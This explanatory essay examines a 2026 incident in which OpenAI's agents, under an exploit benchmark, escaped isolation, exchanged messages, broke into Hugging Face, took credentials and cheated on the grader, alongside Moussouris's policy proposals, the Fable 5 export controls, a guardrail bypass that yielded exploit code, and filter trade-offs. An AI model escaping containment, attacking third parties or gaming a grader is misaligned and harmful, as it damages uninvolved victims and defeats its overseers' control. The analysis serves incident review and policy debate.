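In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI had relaxed their safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead they reached the internet, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models the company hosts.

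The agents gained nothing by it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already got the correct answers by cheating, but kept going because they expected the grader to check how they had solved each task. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

Early accounts of the breach needed substantial correction. When Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) named its GPT-5.6 Sol model and "an even more capable pre-release model", then said a week later that the second was a research prototype it had never meant to release. In August, OpenAI said the prototype drove most of the attack. The reported number of agents changed even more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, compared with one or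 two in earlier accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The most important correction was to OpenAI's account of what it had noticed and when. In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report dates the decisive alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public. It also reveals that in late May a team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

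These details undercut part of Moussouris's account, which follows OpenAI's early description of the breach, and make the incident look worse for OpenAI than her version does. She wrote that the model was "doing exactly what it was told" and got through "gaps nobody knew were there". But one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and some people at OpenAI had known for weeks that agents were getting online.

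The breach also shows that a failure of an AI system can be partly an ordinary software problem. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, and OpenAI reported those flaws to the product's maker in the usual way. Reporting the flaws could not fix the agents' tendency to attack a third party's servers. OpenAI traced that tendency to several causes, including training that had rewarded cheating, and responded with more alignment training, closer monitoring and tighter isolation. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, running a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and tools could cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

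That figure is OpenAI's own, but it is relevant to Moussouris's advice to companies that use AI agents. She tells them to assume that an agent "will stop at nothing to escape its constraints", which is too strong an assumption for the products most companies buy. Her practical recommendations don't depend on that assumption. She says a company should decide what its agents may do, who is responsible for them and how to shut them off, and should watch for unusual behaviour.

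### Her three demands

Moussouris wants the US government to work with AI companies on three changes: containment should match the capability of the model under test, labs should detect escapes before victims do, and notifying anyone affected should be mandatory. She opposes tighter guardrails on public models as a response, partly because guardrails blocked Hugging Face's own investigators.

Moussouris's case for stronger containment follows from how labs run these tests. If a lab removes a model's refusals to find out what it can do, only the test environment is left to contain it. She compares the field to Marie Curie carrying radium in her pockets before anyone knew how to contain it. She overstates the problem when she says that labs have no ability to contain, monitor or disclose, since OpenAI had some of each, though they failed. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments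 and accepted slower research while it repaired the weaknesses. But the promise is voluntary, and a lab in a hurry could drop it.

The record supports Moussouris on detection even more strongly than she knew when she wrote. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. But better detection would have solved only part of the problem. Someone saw the warning in late May, and the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. They cleared up the damage and let the tests resume. Moussouris's older argument about software explains this fairly well: an organisation can find a problem and still have no reliable way to get it to the people who must act. Under ISO/IEC 30111, vendors should settle in advance who is responsible at each stage of handling a vulnerability,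 and an AI lab could do the same for strange behaviour in its tests.

Notification is the hardest of the three to assess. Moussouris complains that it took "several days and public disclosure by the victim" for OpenAI to admit its part in the breach. By OpenAI's timeline, it connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and told Hugging Face the next day. If this is right, a legal duty to notify would have led OpenAI to tell Hugging Face a day sooner at most, while acting on the May warning might have prevented the breach.

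The agents' use of other people's accounts is a better argument for a legal duty. On 28 July OpenAI said that during the Hugging Face incident its models had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and had got into a few more accounts in other evaluations. The models relayed traffic through one of the four, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but the owner of an account that an agent has only read may never notice.

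A duty to notify would help such owners less the later the lab itself finds out. A deadline would address a company that has known for weeks, but a company that hasn't looked also needs an obligation to look. Moussouris's demand for notice doesn't include that obligation, though her demand for detection comes close. OpenAI found these accounts in the review that followed the July breach, and said it would keep notifying the services' owners. A law could set deadlines for both finishing such a review and sending the notices.

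Existing privacy law leaves a gap here. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, requires the organisation responsible for the data to report a breach to the regulator, but that organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The lab may then be the only party able to work out what happened. Requiring the lab to tell the victim is also consistent with Moussouris's objection to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, since a victim, unlike an authority, needs the information to protect itself.

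Moussouris wants notice "when anything escapes the labs", but that wording would need tightening before anyone could enforce it. OpenAI's agents also used public websites to store text and take screenshots, without breaking into them. If the operators of those sites count as affected, labs could send many notices that nobody needs to act on. A rule limited to unauthorised access would cover Hugging Face and the four accounts but not those sites.

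### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Finding out why an incident happened takes more than telling victims what happened. Moussouris has experience of one body that tried to do this for cybersecurity. The US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, under a 2021 executive order, to study major incidents and recommend improvements. The board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* explains that its founders borrowed the idea from other industries. In aviation, for example, investigators work out why an aircraft crashed so that other airlines can avoid the same mistake.

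The board had 15 members from government and business, according to HSToday, and Moussouris was one of them when it published that first report in July 2022. The report covered a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into an enormous number of other products. The board found that the flaw had done less damage than people feared, but that the rush to repair it had worn out security staff and delayed other important work. ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j* recounts a separate post in which Moussouris told organisations to keep a list of the software they run, practise installing updates quickly and learn their vendors' update processes. A commentator in Communications of the ACM believed that the board's report was the first anywhere from a dedicated accident review board for computer security.

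The board published two more reports. In 2023 it examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, and in 2024 it examined a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, which it judged preventable. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, and the board's work stopped in the middle of an inquiry into Chinese hacking of US telephone companies.

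The board had weaknesses from the start. It could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate, whereas the federal agency that investigates air crashes can compel evidence. Its members also included people from the industry it examined, who understand the technology but may have to judge a rival, a customer or a former employer. Its first deputy chair, for example, was a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft. Even so, the Microsoft report shows that a board without legal powers could publish severe criticism of a very large company.

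The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach had some of the same strengths and limits. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how its models had behaved, and they found that the attack was much larger than previously known. But they worked by agreement with OpenAI, and their remit was the models' behaviour, so OpenAI largely investigated its own response to the warnings. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. Fifteen state attorneys general had written to demand more details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

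A standing board for AI incidents could ask about both the models and the company, and with subpoena power it could do so without being invited. Moussouris served on the earlier board, which makes her an obvious person to propose one, but her post on the breach doesn't. In it she calls for containment, detection and notice, without saying who should investigate when they fail.

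## Her case against export controls and strict guardrails on AI models

In June 2026 the US government placed two Anthropic models under export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad or sharing them with foreign nationals. Moussouris had spent 18 months helping to rewrite an earlier export control that had unintentionally restricted security researchers. She thought the government was repeating the mistake.

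### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary 1996 agreement through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology (technology with both legitimate and harmful uses). Members decide unanimously, and each then writes the controls into its own law. Controlled items can still be exported, but only with a government licence.

In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members to add surveillance software to the list. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), the Arab Spring had shown that repressive governments were using Western products to spy on dissidents. The new entry defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

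Members controlled the products that operate or deliver intrusion software, such as the toolkits that companies sell to intelligence agencies, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on development technology caused much of the trouble. Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a German company's product and proves it with a short program that gets past the product's protections and runs a harmless command. Her program fits the definition of intrusion software, so her notes on how to build it are arguably technology for developing it, and she needs a licence to send them to the company. Moussouris said that even a white paper describing an intrusion technique would have needed one, according to CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy*. People responding to a live attack had the same problem,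 because they send the attackers' tools to colleagues in other countries to study.

The US Commerce Department published its own, even broader draft rule in May 2015. It removed exemptions for commercially available software, and officials said potentially any exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) would need a licence to be sent abroad or shared with a foreign national. The department received almost 300 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many warned that the rule could cripple legitimate research. The department dropped the draft, and the US government went back to Wassenaar to change the text.

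Moussouris and Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware joined the negotiations as technical experts in June 2016. That December the members tightened one phrase but refused the wider changes. Moussouris called the result a "bummer" and said the rule would "impede the internet's firefighters", according to Abdollah (2016), in *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools*. A year later the members agreed to exempt technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Under the US definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2021), disclosure includes reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it and analysing it with them.

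She had won a narrower control. In a December 2017 article for The Hill, *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, Moussouris called the new text a victory "not of perfection, but of progress". The United States adopted the control in 2021, with an exception that lets companies export these tools to most destinations without a licence. The exception excludes some governments and countries, and it doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool to break into a system without permission.

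It's harder to say how much damage the original wording did. By her account, every member except the United States had put it into national rules. She reported that researchers were censoring themselves, and wrote that licensing paperwork could have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. But the wording was already in force in European countries when WannaCry spread in May 2017, and she didn't name any response that a licence had delayed.

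### Encryption in the 1990s

Her other precedent is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. This made exporting it "effectively impossible", according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Wassenaar Restrictions on Speech* (2015), and so made encryption uneconomic to build into ordinary products. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed a few lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, with a warning that the shirt was a munition, and encouraged people to wear it across the border. Moussouris has proposed a new version of the shirt for Fable 5.

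In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that browsers and web services shipped weak encryption because of these controls, and that attackers took advantage. She concludes that "over-controlling dual-use technology only weakens your own side". The history does show that export limits can make products worse at home. But encryption mainly protects its user, and the government feared losing its ability to read messages. A model that finds software flaws can also help its user break into someone else's computer, so the case for controlling it is stronger.

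### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict cybersecurity guardrails, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its guardrails, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one.

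The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

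Anthropic had shown Moussouris the Amazon paper privately and asked for her opinion. Willison (2026) quotes her telling The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. She published her assessment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* and said there that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. This makes her account valuable but hard to check, since Anthropic, a party to the dispute, had chosen her as the reviewer.

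The choice also annoyed the White House. Kahn (2026), citing Axios, wrote in Fortune that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Masnick (2026) concluded that this was the real reason for the order, but in the passage he quoted, Axios reported only that the optics "added fuel to the fire".

Moussouris also signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures by 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and about 100 a day later. The signatories included senior people at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Their signatures are good evidence that security professionals value these models, but by Moussouris's account her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon paper, so the signatures don't confirm her reading of it.

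On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Her argument

Moussouris says the researchers asked for ordinary defensive work, part of the cycle of finding, fixing and testing that security teams repeat every day. The flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers, so the paper didn't show Fable 5 finding unknown flaws in real products.

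Moussouris then argues that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse for defenders, because a model has to recognise a flaw to repair it. Kahn pointed out that an attacker could use the same answer to learn where the flaw is. Moussouris accepts that the technology is dual-use, but thinks its value to defenders is greater.

She then argues that attackers can use other models. These could also find the bugs in the paper, and many have weaker guardrails, so their users don't need a bypass. Some are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no US order can recall them. She concludes that the controls hold back defenders, who obey them, without slowing attackers.

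Anthropic's later tests support her view of the paper itself. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration.

The signatories said both that Fable 5 was no better than its rivals at this work and that losing it badly hurt defenders. These claims are in some tension, but they are consistent if the bypass exposed only abilities its rivals shared, while the order took away everything Fable 5 could do, including the harder work at which it was better. That is a good argument against a total shutdown, but a weaker one against a filter that diverts only some requests.

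If fixing is the bottleneck, as Moussouris argues, and human checking delays most repairs, then a 19-day shutdown of the best model probably didn't change the backlog much. A long ban would matter more, since these models also write and test fixes.

### The government's case

The government's best argument rests on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 being the same model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and it had kept that version from the public. If Fable 5's guardrails fail, anyone with an account has a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Within three days of the launch, a trusted partner had found a way past part of the guardrails.

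Officials couldn't know whether someone else would find a wider gap. Anthropic itself expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks, which unlock a class of harmful abilities, and an attacker who found one would have good reason to keep it secret. Switching a model off for a few weeks is expensive but reversible, whereas a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid may do irreversible harm.

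David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The article also cites a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their talks about the bypass.

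This is a serious argument for being able to stop a release quickly, and Anthropic accepts that the government should have that power under a transparent legal process. But it doesn't justify the order very well. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack, and nothing in the public accounts of the Amazon paper suggests that the bypass unlocked that ability. An export control was also a strange remedy, since a faulty guardrail is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the bypass still unfixed.

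Part of the difficulty was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily other people can find it

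The Amazon bypass would score very low on the first. The scheme essentially triages guardrail bypasses. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for reporting these bypasses, which most AI vendors still exclude from their policies.

### Anthropic's case for filters

Fable 5's main filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately adds a safety margin by setting them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Someone who finds a small gap in the filters then usually reaches only this margin, not the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It knew this would frustrate users, but wanted to make everything else the model could do widely available.

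On this view, strict filters make a public release possible. Anthropic acted on this view at the June launch, when it released Fable 5 to everyone but kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for chosen partners. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards. Weaker filters might therefore leave defenders with fewer public models.

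Moussouris wants to remove only the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders and those that use a lot of computing power. In her July post she wrote that "not all guardrails need to go". She wants defenders to have broad access quickly, and points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. This is the main weakness of limiting the best models to chosen partners. The partners tend to be large and well staffed, while the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source code may have nobody to apply on their behalf.

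### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models had no lag on the abilities described in the Amazon paper, because Kimi K2.7 could already match them in June. It is still unclear how soon such models will match the full abilities of Mythos 5. Moussouris predicted that many foreign and open-weight systems would do so "within months".

Stamos took a similar view, telling Axios in June that open-source Chinese models weren't far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws.

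Her forecast is therefore plausible for finding bugs, but neither of them gave a measurement, and planning and carrying out a whole attack is harder. A better test would be whether an open-weight model can complete both simulated environments that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Mythos was the first model to complete both, according to Kahn.

If Moussouris is right, a restriction on US models would delay attackers by months, not years. Those months could still be useful. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If there is still time to prepare, attackers can't yet have everything they need, which counts against her claim that restrictions do nothing to slow them. But the delay is wasted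 if defenders lose access too, and the June order cut off the Glasswing partners along with everyone else.

### What the new filter costs

Moussouris wrote in June that the behaviour in the paper "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. Her first claim now looks too strong, because Anthropic's new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, though that figure is weak evidence about variations on it. Her second claim is better supported, since Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks".

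It didn't say how much more often, and even a low rate would affect many people. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the filter catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 from attackers and about 10,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is typical of filters that look for something rare.

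A false alarm does less harm than an outright refusal, because Fable 5 passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Moussouris's own evidence weakens her case here. If weaker models could find every flaw described in the Amazon paper, defenders lose little when one of them handles similar work. They lose more on difficult work, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. Moussouris also quotes Anthropic's complaint that an earlier filter "refused too many harmless queries", but that filter was a prototype the company considered impractical to deploy.

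Her most persuasive example is the Hugging Face breach, in which guardrails on AI models blocked the company's own responders. To find out what an intruder did, responders may have to give a model the intruder's commands and malicious code, which a filter can easily mistake for preparation for an attack. The attacking agents weren't blocked, because OpenAI had relaxed their safeguards for a test. Other responders face the same problem, which David Bianco of the security group Cisco Talos calls a "safety penalty" that hampers live incident response (Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*).

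Slow, case-by-case approval does not help a company already under attack. Vendors could approve response teams in advance, as organisations do with the outside firms they call in an emergency. This would address much of her objection without removing the filters for everyone else, though vendors would have to include small and foreign organisations.

### Is using a model like sharing research?

Moussouris's comparison with Wassenaar depends partly on whether giving someone access to an AI model resembles sending research across a border. It clearly does in one respect, because US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even within the United States. Both the 2015 draft and the 2026 order therefore threatened to divide security teams by nationality. A patch or test that a model writes may also be what a finder needs to send to a foreign vendor.

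But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on hosted services, so their users never receive the models. The researcher in Ohio can't get her notes back once she emails them to Germany, whereas Anthropic can inspect requests, close an account or withdraw a model entirely. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate misuse. The company's remaining control after access begins weakens the case for a blanket export control. It also makes guardrails more defensible than the original Wassenaar wording, since they can block one request and allow the next without a wait for a licence.

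The Wassenaar exemptions also depend on purpose, which a filter can't easily detect. They apply when people exchange technology for disclosure or incident response. Moussouris told CyberScoop that arms-control specialists dislike exemptions based on use because they think them too easy to get around. The problem is harder for an AI company because a defender and an attacker can type identical words. The company can learn more by checking users' identities and monitoring their activity over time, but that reduces privacy and slows access for newcomers. The Wassenaar negotiators accepted the risk of abuse in 2017 because they were persuaded that no licensing system could keep up with the exchanges defenders needed to make.
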